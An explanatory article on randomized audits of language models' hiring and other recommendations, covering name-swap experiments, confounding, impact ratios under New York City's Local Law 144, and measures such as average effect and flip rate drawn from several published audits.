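# Randomized audits of language model recommendations

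## How a randomized audit of a language model works

A randomized audit of a language model is an experiment that measures what the model's recommendations depend on. An auditor takes a request for advice, such as whether to interview a job applicant, changes part of it at random, and records how the advice changes. People now ask language models for such advice about applicants, loans, patients and products. The reasons for a recommendation are hard to determine from the billions of numbers inside a model, so the auditor studies only its inputs and outputs.

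An auditor puts the name Emily Walsh at the top of an invented applicant's résumé for an office job and asks a model whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. The auditor then sends the same résumé under the name Lakisha Washington. The two requests are otherwise identical, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

### From a prompt to a recommendation

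A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over answers, and each answer is one draw from it. Suppose the model's chance of answering yes is 70% for Emily Walsh's résumé and 66% for Lakisha Washington's. An auditor who asks once about each will often get two yeses and miss the difference.

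A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. With only two possible answers, this raises the odds of yes to the power of one over the temperature. High temperatures pull the probabilities together, low ones push them apart, and at zero the software always takes the most probable answer. For the invented résumé the arithmetic gives:

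| Temperature | Yes, Emily Walsh | Yes, Lakisha Washington | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 58.2% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 66.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 79.0% | 5.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap disappears at temperature zero because "yes" is the more likely answer under both names. At that setting, the name changes the answer only for borderline résumés, where it can move the chance of a "yes" across 50%.

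A model's recommendation can take several forms. It can be a yes or no on each applicant, as in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). It can be a score, as in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, where models rated candidates from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). It can also be a ranking, which a hospital might want for waiting patients, or a single choice among several options. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had models pick one hotel out of five. They also note that since 2025 major assistants have let people book a hotel inside the chat. If a model acts as an agent and makes the purchase itself, the purchase counts as its recommendation.

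### The experiments on employers

Researchers first used audits to study decisions made by people. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms* that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. These studies often sent out testers of different races to pose as equally qualified customers or job applicants. But two people never match in everything, and testers who know the study's purpose may act differently because of it.

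Written applications avoid both problems. A correspondence audit sends matched applications that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name. Researchers had used the technique mainly in Britain before Bertrand and Mullainathan used it in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They built a bank of résumés from real résumés on two job sites, removing names and contact details and moving each career from Boston to Chicago or from Chicago to Boston. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick first names that were far more common among white babies than Black babies, or the reverse, and dropped names that people in a Chicago street survey did not associate with the expected race.

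The researchers typically sent four résumés to each job ad, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one of each kind to carry a distinctively Black name and gave the other two distinctively white names. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 ads with 4,870 résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names (about one in 10) and 6.45% of those with Black names (about one in 15), a gap of 3.20 percentage points.

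This gap is evidence about the effect of names because the names were assigned at random. Résumés with white names listed 7.86 years of experience on average and résumés with Black names 7.83, and 72% of each group had a college degree. Random assignment also balances, on average, qualities that nobody thought to measure, so luck is the only other explanation for the gap. A confidence interval shows how much luck could plausibly contribute. A 95% interval is a range computed by a rule that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. If the résumés are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. It excludes zero, but the size of the effect remains uncertain, partly because no applicant heard back for 83% of the ads, and those ads provided no evidence about names.

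In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, applying for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and usually sending four pairs of applications per job. One application in each pair, chosen at random, had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. The experiment also randomized signals of sex, age, sexual orientation, gender identity and political leaning. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

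Kline and colleagues applied to the same company hundreds of times, so they could also study companies individually, and they found that the racial gap varied widely between companies. At 23 companies, the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants was strong enough that the researchers expected no more than 5% of those findings to be false alarms.

### From employers to algorithms

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using audit studies to test algorithms instead of employers and landlords. They pointed out that an individual system is worth studying in this case, because one search engine or video site may serve most of a country. The housing audits of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, since no single landlord mattered much.

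In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing online platforms. Researchers could read a platform's code, survey its users, collect its pages automatically, send in programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or recruit people to act as testers. Surveying users and collecting pages involve no random assignment, which makes causes hard to establish, and Sandvig and colleagues admitted that "audit" was a stretch for some of the designs. The sock puppet design is closest to the classic experiment, and audits that send fictitious applicants to a language model derive from it. The obstacle at the time was legal, because posing as users could break a platform's terms and perhaps US computer crime law. Companies that train language models now sell access by the request, so an auditor can send thousands of résumés as a paying customer.

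The handbook *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. One of its examples is a study by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor. A search for her own name had brought up a Google ad suggesting an arrest record that did not exist. Sweeney collected the ads for more than 2,000 names and found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. An audit can show that an input affects the output without showing why, and Sweeney's study could not establish the cause. Advertisers might have targeted the names, or Google's software might have learned which ads people clicked.

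Metaxa and colleagues also distinguish audits from two kinds of routine software testing. An A/B test shows users different versions of a product to learn about the users, while an audit studies the system. A test suite passes or fails a program on each case, but an audit's findings appear only across many cases, because a single rejected résumé cannot show whether the applicant's name affected the decision.

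### One audit, step by step

The auditor first chooses a decision to study. Gao and colleagues chose the first screening of applicants for entry-level jobs, in which they asked the model whether to advance a candidate to a phone call. The outcome is what the auditor records from the model's answer, in this case a yes or no.

The auditor next needs base profiles, which are the résumés or other files where the names will appear. The auditor can write them, as Gao and colleagues did when they generated schools, degrees and past jobs to suit some 6,000 real job postings, or collect real ones. Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and kept the 801 that contained both a résumé and a video interview. Real files have the detail and untidiness of those a deployed model would process. They also contain the real applicant's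 name and pronouns, which Gaebler and colleagues had to replace throughout, including in the interview transcripts.

The treatment is the part of the input that the auditor sets. In the running example, it is the name, which has two versions. A serious audit needs more than two names, because a model might react to something specific to "Emily Walsh" that is unrelated to race. Gao and colleagues took their names from the lists used in the two employer experiments. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Names also convey things besides race, a separate problem that a later section discusses.

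The auditor then assigns the treatment at random. Each résumé has two potential outcomes, the answer it would get under one name and the answer it would get under the other. With an employer, the auditor can observe only one of them, because sending the same résumé again under a new name would give the experiment away, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages across different résumés. If a model receives each request separately, with no memory of the last, the auditor can test the same résumé under both names, as many times as the budget allows. The auditor still randomizes which names from the list go on which résumé, so that no name ends up tied to one kind of job. If a single prompt contains several competing candidates, the auditor must also assign the names among them at random.

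The prompt and the settings have to stay the same for both names. Gao and colleagues told every model to act as a hiring manager and reply with exactly one lowercase word, and they set the temperature to zero. That temperature setting is no longer always available. Users in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quote an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models, documents a similar error for Claude Fable 5.1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to that model succeed, but the service silently ignores the temperature. An auditor who believed the setting had worked might ask each question only once and mistake one random draw for the model's fixed answer.

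Newer models have other settings that an audit should hold constant and report. OpenAI, for example, offers up to seven levels of "reasoning effort", which limits how much a model reasons before it answers. An audit should also report the exact model version. OpenAI has announced an April 1, 2027 shutdown for a model dated November 13, 2025, after which outsiders will no longer be able to repeat an audit on that version.

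Collecting the answers is mostly automatic, but it needs a rule for replies that do not follow the expected format. Gao and colleagues took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply as the answer and excluded replies that had neither. An auditor who does this should count the exclusions separately for each group of names, because if a model declined to answer more often for one group, dropping those replies could hide part of the effect.

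The simplest way to compare the answers is to subtract the share of yeses under Black names from the share under white names. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 résumés, each once under a white name and once under a Black name, and gets 620 yeses for the white names and 590 for the Black ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. Of these résumés, 80 got a yes only under the white name, 50 got a yes only under the Black name, and the other 870 got the same answer twice. The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the same totals had come from 2,000 different résumés, half with each kind of name, the interval would run from about −1.3 to 7.3 points and would include zero. Using each résumé under both names removes the differences between résumés from the comparison, so the same number of requests gives a more precise estimate.

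The calculation assumes that the résumés are independent. But Gao and colleagues made four pairs for every job posting, and a posting's quirks may affect all four. So they computed their intervals by randomly resampling whole postings 2,000 times and measuring how much the gap varied.

### What auditors vary

The most common treatment is an attribute, a feature of the person or thing being judged, such as a name. An audit can randomize several attributes at once. In a conjoint design, each attribute is set independently at random, as Baig and colleagues did with the guest rating, price and other features of hotels.

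Auditors also change the scenario around the profile. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every mention of the Texas district, which is racially diverse, with a mostly white district in West Virginia, in case the models' ratings depended on what they had learned about the place. Auditors can also reword the request without changing its meaning, and Baig and colleagues wrote their request for a hotel in nine ways. Finally, auditors can vary the conditions under which the model answers, such as the temperature or the format of the reply. In the hotel audit, the model had to give its choice before its reason in some prompts and after it in others.

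An auditor can randomly assign a scenario, wording or condition to each request, as with names, or rerun the whole audit under each version. Gaebler and colleagues reran their audit with the West Virginia district. A rerun shows whether the effect of a name persists in the new setting. To measure how the setting itself affects the recommendations, the auditor has to compare answers to the same résumés across the two runs.

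## How randomized audits differ from correlational evaluations

A correlational evaluation compares a model's recommendations across groups or features as they occur in existing cases, rather than assigning those features in an experiment. For example, a company that screens applicants with a language model could look up how many of last year's Black and white applicants the model recommended. This comparison uses real applicants and data the company already has. But a gap between the groups could come from the names or from any other difference between the applications.

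Besides selection rates, an evaluation can compare a model's scores for different groups of people on a benchmark, a standard set of cases with known answers. Eightfold AI's *Evaluating the promise and pitfalls of LLMs in hiring decisions*, for example, compares the company's own commercial hiring model with language models on accuracy and on differences in scoring rates between groups. If a model diagnoses 85% of men's cases correctly and 80% of women's, the gap may exist only because the women's cases were harder.

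Evaluators also look for patterns in the logs of deployed systems. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, describe a chatbot whose users ask about homework or relationships. If homework questions get more factual answers, and students doing homework use the chatbot more, factual answers will correlate with heavier use in the logs. But adding facts to relationship advice might not help the users who ask for it, or might annoy them.

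An evaluator with no data can ask a model to name real doctors or hotels. Suppose a model lists ten good cardiologists in Chicago and two are women. To interpret that count, the evaluator needs to know how many of the city's cardiologists are women, and even then the men on the list may have practiced longer or appeared more often in the news. A model might also name mostly hotels with high guest ratings, but those hotels may have better locations and more reviews too. Baig and colleagues could separate the effects of such features because they set each one at random.

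### Confounding

A confounder is something that affects the outcome and differs between the groups being compared, like the type of question in the chatbot example. Suppose a model recommends 80% of experienced applicants and 40% of inexperienced ones, and names have no effect. In group A, 70% of the applicants are experienced, and in group B, 30%. The model then recommends 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68% of group A and 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52% of group B. Group B's rate is about 76% of group A's, even though changing the name on an application would never change the model's answer.

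Suppose a second model works the same way but adds 16 percentage points to the chance of a recommendation for every applicant with a group B name. It recommends 96% of group B's experienced applicants and 56% of the inexperienced ones, which comes to 68% overall, the same as for group A.

| Model | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's | Effect of a group B name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names | 68% | 52% | 0.76 | 0 points |
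| Adds 16 points for group B | 68% | 68% | 1.00 | +16 points |

The gap in selection rates between the groups equals the effect of putting an A name instead of a B name on group B's applications, plus the gap that would remain if every application carried an A name. This is 0 + 16 = 16 points for the first model and −16 + 16 = 0 for the second. The selection rates give only the total, so someone who looked only at them would wrongly suspect the first model of name bias and clear the second. Randomly assigning names removes the remaining gap, because applications with A names and those with B names then have, on average, the same mix of experience and other characteristics.

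An evaluator can try to get the same result from existing data by comparing similar applicants. Among experienced applicants in this example, the first model recommends 80% of each group, and the second recommends 80% of group A and 96% of group B. This comparison works only because experience is the one relevant difference between the groups. Real applicants also differ in their schooling, past employers and writing style, and an evaluator can adjust only for differences that appear in the data.

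### The impact ratio and New York City's hiring law

Employment regulators have mostly relied on a correlational measure called the impact ratio, or adverse impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For group B under the first model, it is 52/68 = 0.76. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has long flagged ratios below 0.8 under its "four-fifths rule".

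*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows the EEOC in also requiring that the gap be statistically significant. The test divides the gap by its standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce, and requires a result of at least 1.96. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the selection rate of both groups combined and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The first model's 16-point gap meets this condition with 100 applicants in each group, where the result is 2.31, but not with 50 in each group, where it is 1.63.

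New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a "bias audit" if they use automated tools to classify or recommend candidates. According to CIO Dive, the city set enforcement to begin on July 5, 2023. Gaebler and colleagues write that an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by race and gender, and the results must be public. A low ratio creates no legal duty, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them. In the law's first six months, only 19 audits appeared. The required calculation involves no experiment, and it would give 0.76 for the model that ignores names and a perfect 1.00 for the model that adds 16 points.

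The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller had concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the responsible city agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In a November 2026 client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from that agency.

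The federal four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. By contrast, Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) describes a state amendment that explicitly bans neutral practices with discriminatory effects, whatever the intent. Local Law 144 is a New York City law, so withdrawing the federal guidelines would not by itself end the audits.

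### Two analyses of the same 801 applications

Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios for the Texas teaching applications and then ran a randomized audit on the same files. Of the 801 applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were white and 10% were Hispanic. The researchers had no self-reported data on race or gender, so one of them judged both from the interview videos. A second person who checked 50 of the videos agreed on gender in 98% of cases and on race in 90%.

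To calculate the impact ratios, the researchers gave the original applications to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and asked for a written summary and ratings from 1 to 5. They counted an applicant as selected if the overall hiring rating reached a threshold of 3, 4 or 5. They divided women's selection rate by men's, and the rates of Black and Hispanic applicants by that of white applicants, so the ratios could exceed 1.

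The result depended on the threshold. When only a score of 5 counted, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. At a threshold of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women about equally. At 3, it selected all the groups at nearly equal rates.

Such a reversal can happen when one group's ratings are more spread out. Suppose 100 white applicants get 20 fives, 60 fours and 20 threes, and 100 Black applicants get 25 fives, 45 fours and 30 threes. For the same ratings, the ratio of Black to white applicants selected is 25/20 = 1.25 if the employer's cutoff is 5, 70/80 = 0.88 if it is 4, and 1.00 if it is 3.

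The ratios were also imprecise. The pool had about 360 Black and 312 white applicants. If the model selected half of each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in selection rates would extend about 7.6 percentage points in either direction. Even a precise ratio would not have shown why the selection rates differed, because the women and minority applicants might have been better qualified.

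The randomized audit addressed that question by creating eight versions of each application, 6,408 in all. Gaebler and colleagues used North Carolina voter records to choose 20 full names that strongly signaled each combination of race and gender. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, picked at random regardless of race, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. To check that the signals worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended identity at rates usually above 90%.

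Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the study as *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. It covers 11 models, up from eight in the 2024 draft. Their *Supplemental Material* lists the versions, current as of July 27, 2024:

| Company | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Instant, Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
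| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B |

The models slightly favored women and applicants who were not white, the reverse of the racial gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. The rating differences amounted to a few percentage points in hiring rates and were largest at the highest thresholds. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers left out the interviews or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. Mixtral 8x7B's results are less reliable because it gave unusable replies to about a quarter of the requests, and did so 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones.

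Impact ratios varied much more across the 11 models than the effects of names did, largely because some models gave higher ratings than others. Almost every model would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some threshold. Claude Instant never gave a Black or Hispanic applicant a rating of 5, so its impact ratio at that threshold was zero, although names associated with those groups did not lower ratings in the experiment.

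At a threshold of 4, GPT-3.5 selected white applicants more often from the real pool, but on average it rated the same application higher under a Black or Hispanic name. Both results can be true, as in the worked example, though the imprecise ratio may also have been due to chance.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the name effects came from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try to correct a model's biases, but they did not test this. Whether such effects are wrongful is a separate question. All 11 models are more than two years old, and developers keep changing how they train models, so a company that uses a newer model needs a new audit.

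### Unequal outcomes without names

A model that never receives names will always pass a name-swap test, but it can still select groups at very different rates, as the first model in the worked example does. Similarly, GPT-3.5's impact ratios changed little when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications.

The remaining text also contained clues to the applicants' race and gender. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict both, and it did about as well with the edited files as with the originals. For example, an applicant might have held a job that mostly women hold, or speak a dialect common in one ethnic group. Such details are proxies, inputs that track a protected attribute without stating it. Swapping names leaves these proxies in place, so it cannot reveal their effects.

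Bommasani and colleagues studied a system whose input contained no names. The company pymetrics screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were not language models, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one before using it.

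The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The pooled results look acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. For Asian applicants, the rate was 53.3% and the ratio 0.91.

The disparities were worse when measured by position. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant after correcting for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-favored group, about 41,000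 more applications would have passed.

Pooling can hide such gaps because the position is a confounder. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 80% of Black applicants for the warehouse and 40% for finance, and 60% of white applicants for each. With equal numbers applying for each job, the pooled rate is 60% for both groups, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1.00, even though it is 0.67 in finance. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's guidance on Local Law 144 does not address this problem. The city's example calculation appears to merge all the data, even across employers.

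The records also included the same people's applications to different employers. Among applicants who sought ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than expected if the ten decisions were independent. The researchers found no such excess in the résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues. An audit of a single model would not reveal this pattern, because it arises when many employers buy from one company.

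But the pymetrics records cannot explain the racial gaps. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted success at work, and fewer than half of the applicants had reported their race. Under US law, a large gap can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer did anything illegal. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Answering it takes evidence about how the people hired perform, which neither an impact ratio nor a name swap provides.

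### Using both methods

A randomized audit tests whether a recommendation would change if a particular input changed, while a correlational evaluation measures who gets recommended among the people who actually apply. An employer needs both, partly because fixing one problem can expose another. If the developer of the second model in the worked example removed the 16-point bonus, the name effect would fall to zero, but group B's impact ratio would drop from 1.00 to 0.76.

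The employer would then have to find out which input produces the remaining gap, and an experiment can help with that too. If an auditor gave every applicant the same level of experience, the model would recommend the two groups equally often, which would identify experience as the source. Whether the employer should keep using experience would depend on whether the job requires it. In a Manhattan Institute (2026) release on tests of language models, Rozado, who ran the tests, similarly advises employers both to hide names and other demographic cues where they can and to track outcomes across groups for any remaining disparity.

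Bommasani and colleagues also used real applicants as base profiles. They picked 1,000 pymetrics applicants at random and had the company run their gameplay data through 495 of its models, most of which had never assessed them. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, including those whom pymetrics had rejected for every job they sought. Since each applicant's data went through many models, differences between applicants could not explain why one person's results varied.

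Logs can also contain unplanned experiments, because a chatbot's answers are usually random draws and a user who received one answer could have received another. Athey and colleagues propose that companies record at least one answer the user did not get, and how likely it was compared with the one the user did get. These records make it possible to estimate how a feature of the answers, such as factual content, affects users, even if the type of question confounds the ordinary logs. The estimate includes the effects of whatever else tends to accompany facts in the chatbot's answers. The audits described so far measure an earlier step, how an input changes the recommendation, and not how the recommendation affects the person who receives it.

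## Which causal effect an audit measures

An audit measures how an input changes a model's recommendations, but auditors can summarize that change in several ways. Changing a name might shift the average recommendation a little, or it might reverse many individual recommendations without moving the average. An auditor should therefore state in advance which quantity the audit will estimate, called the estimand, and over which cases.

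### Defining the effect

Y(a, s, p) is the model's answer when attribute a appears in base profile s under prompt p. In the running example, a is the name, s is the rest of the résumé, and p is the request to decide on a phone interview. Y can be 1 for yes and 0 for no, or a score. Because the model draws its answers at random, Y can differ between two identical requests. Its expected value, E[Y(a, s, p)], is the average over infinitely many repeats of the same request. For yes-or-no answers, this is the chance of a yes, which was 70% for Emily Walsh and 66% for Lakisha Washington.

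With W for a white name and B for a Black name, the main estimands are:

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Effect in one case | E[Y(W, s, p)] − E[Y(B, s, p)] |
| Average effect | The mean of that difference over a stated set of cases |
| Flip rate | The chance that Y(W, s, p) and Y(B, s, p) differ, averaged over the same cases |
| Effect on spread | The variance of Y under W minus its variance under B, across cases and repeats |

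For the invented résumé, the effect in one case is 70 − 66 = 4 percentage points. An average effect needs more description because it depends on which résumés, jobs, names and wordings it includes, and on the model's settings, such as the temperature. When Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, they switched off its reasoning, so their result might not hold for an employer who leaves it on.

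### Asking about both versions

An auditor can observe both potential outcomes for the same résumé when testing a language model, but not when testing an employer. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) had a language model generate thousands of datasets with both outcomes for every case, then tested how well popular statistical methods could recover the effects from data with only one outcome per case. Even the best methods estimated effects in individual cases poorly. An auditor who can give the model both versions of a résumé does not have to rely on those methods.

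Each answer is one random draw, so to estimate the effect for a single résumé, the auditor has to repeat both requests many times and compare the shares of yeses. If the chance of a yes is 70% under one name and 66% under the other, it takes about 1,000 requests under each name to get a 95% interval for the difference that extends 4 points either way. Most auditors are more interested in the average effect, so they spread their requests over many résumés and ask about each one only once or a few times.

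### Why auditors still randomize

Auditors need random assignment mainly when there are too many combinations of names and résumé details to test them all. With two names and 100 résumés, an auditor can simply run all 200 combinations. But a résumé with ten details that each come in eight versions can take 8¹⁰ forms, or about 1.07 billion, which is too many to run. A random sample of a few thousand still gives a good estimate of the average, and its precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible résumés. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment of this kind with about 361,000 fictitious résumés. It found that leading models favored women and put Black men at a disadvantage even when qualifications were identical.

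Randomization also separates attributes that usually go together. Someone who writes résumés by hand will tend to give graduates of famous universities better jobs, as in real life, and then cannot tell which of the two impressed the model. If a computer picks the university and the jobs independently, each has its own measurable average effect. (In a conjoint design, this is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE.)

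The order and timing of requests can matter too. Suppose an auditor sends all the white names on Monday and all the Black names on Tuesday, and the company updates the model overnight. Any change in responses caused by the update would then look like an effect of race. Sending the requests in random order spreads such changes evenly over both groups. When two applicants appear in the same prompt, the auditor should also randomize who comes first.

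Finally, assigning names at random makes the comparison fair for whatever résumés the audit uses, and an auditor who also chooses the cases at random can extend the result to the population they came from. Gao and colleagues drew entry-level job postings to match the mix of large companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' averages therefore describe entry-level jobs at companies like those, and might not hold for surgeons or for jobs at small family firms.

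### Average effect and flip rate

Suppose an auditor submits each of 100 résumés under both a white name and a Black name, to a model that always gives the same answer to the same request. Ten résumés get a yes only under the white name, ten get a yes only under the Black name, and 80 get the same answer under both. The average effect is (10 − 10)/100 = 0, because both groups of names get the same number of yeses. The flip rate, which is the share of résumés for which the name changes the answer, is (10 + 10)/100 = 20%.

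For yes-or-no answers, the average effect is the share of answers that flip from no to yes minus the share that flip from yes to no, and the flip rate is the sum of the two shares. So an average effect of 3 percentage points means at least 3% of the answers flipped, while an average effect of zero is consistent with any flip rate.

The flip rate can also overstate the effect of a name. Suppose a model answers yes or no at random with equal probability, whatever the name. Its answers under two names will differ half the time, giving a flip rate of 50% even though the name has no effect. The auditor can detect this by sending the identical request twice. Those answers will also differ half the time, so the flips are not evidence that the name matters.

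Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. On such a platform, an auditor who scored a CV once under each of two names would learn very little about the effect of the names.

If the chance of a yes is q under one name and r under the other, two independent answers, one under each name, differ with probability q(1 − r) + r(1 − q). Two independent answers under the same name differ with probability 2q(1 − q) for the first name and 2r(1 − r) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the first probability leaves (q − r)², the square of the effect in that case. For Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, the flip rate is 43.60% and the average baseline is 43.44%. The difference is 0.16 percentage points, or 0.0016, which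 is the square of an effect of 0.04.

Over many cases, the excess flip rate is the average of the squared effects. Squaring keeps effects in opposite directions from canceling, but it also makes small effects very hard to detect. If a name lowered each of 100,000 applicants' chance of a yes by 4 percentage points, about 4,000 fewer would get a yes, but the flip rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points. In the example with 100 résumés, the excess flip rate is 20% and the average effect is zero. An auditor who reports both the excess flip rate and the average effect will catch both small effects in one direction and large effects that cancel.

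### Flips in the audit of 14 models

Gao and colleagues published enough detail to compare the two measures. They ran 24,024 matched pairs, built on 6,006 job postings, through each of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white names than for Black names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43), close to the raw gap of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. All 13 later models had higher yes rates for Black names, though four of those gaps could have been due to chance.

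| Model | Yes only under the white name | Yes only under the Black name | Average effect | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

(For Llama and Gemma, the two counts follow from the total number of flips and the average effect.)

Llama's average effect is about 1.4 times the size of GPT-3.5's, but its flip rate is 2.6 times as high. In 1,460 pairs, Llama answered yes only for the white name, even though it favored Black names on average. A report that gave only the average effect of −3.01 points would not show those pairs.

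Some of these flips may be noise. Gao and colleagues asked about each version once and treated the answers as fixed because they had set the temperature to zero. But the software that runs large models can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, which is why Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, sent every request twice. Random flips go in both directions about equally, so they would not create a gap like GPT-3.5's, where flips toward white names outnumbered the others by more than two to one. They would still inflate the flip rate, and measuring by how much would require repeating identical requests.

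### Effects on the spread

When a model gives scores, a name can change how widely the scores vary without changing their average. Suppose 100 résumés all score 3 out of 5 under one name, while under another name 50 score 2 and 50 score 4. The average is 3 both times. An employer who interviews everyone who scores at least 4 would interview nobody under the first name and half the applicants under the second. With yes-or-no answers, the spread adds no information, because the variance is the share of yeses times the share of noes.

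*JobFair* (2024) tested for both kinds of effect. Ten language models scored male, female and gender-neutral versions of each résumé. The researchers converted the scores to ranks, then compared the genders' average ranks to test for what they called Level bias and the variances of their ranks to test for Spread bias. Seven of the ten models ranked men significantly lower in at least one industry, and none showed Spread bias. Equal spread does not rule out flips. The earlier example had ten flips in each direction, and both the average and the spread were the same under the two names.

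Nghiem and colleagues looked for name effects in extreme cases. They studied how models summarize résumés for whoever will judge them, a task that often comes before the recommendation. They built 1,073 artificial résumés covering 232 job titles, paired them with real job ads, and put eight names on each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Four models produced 982,656 summaries. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant fitted the job.

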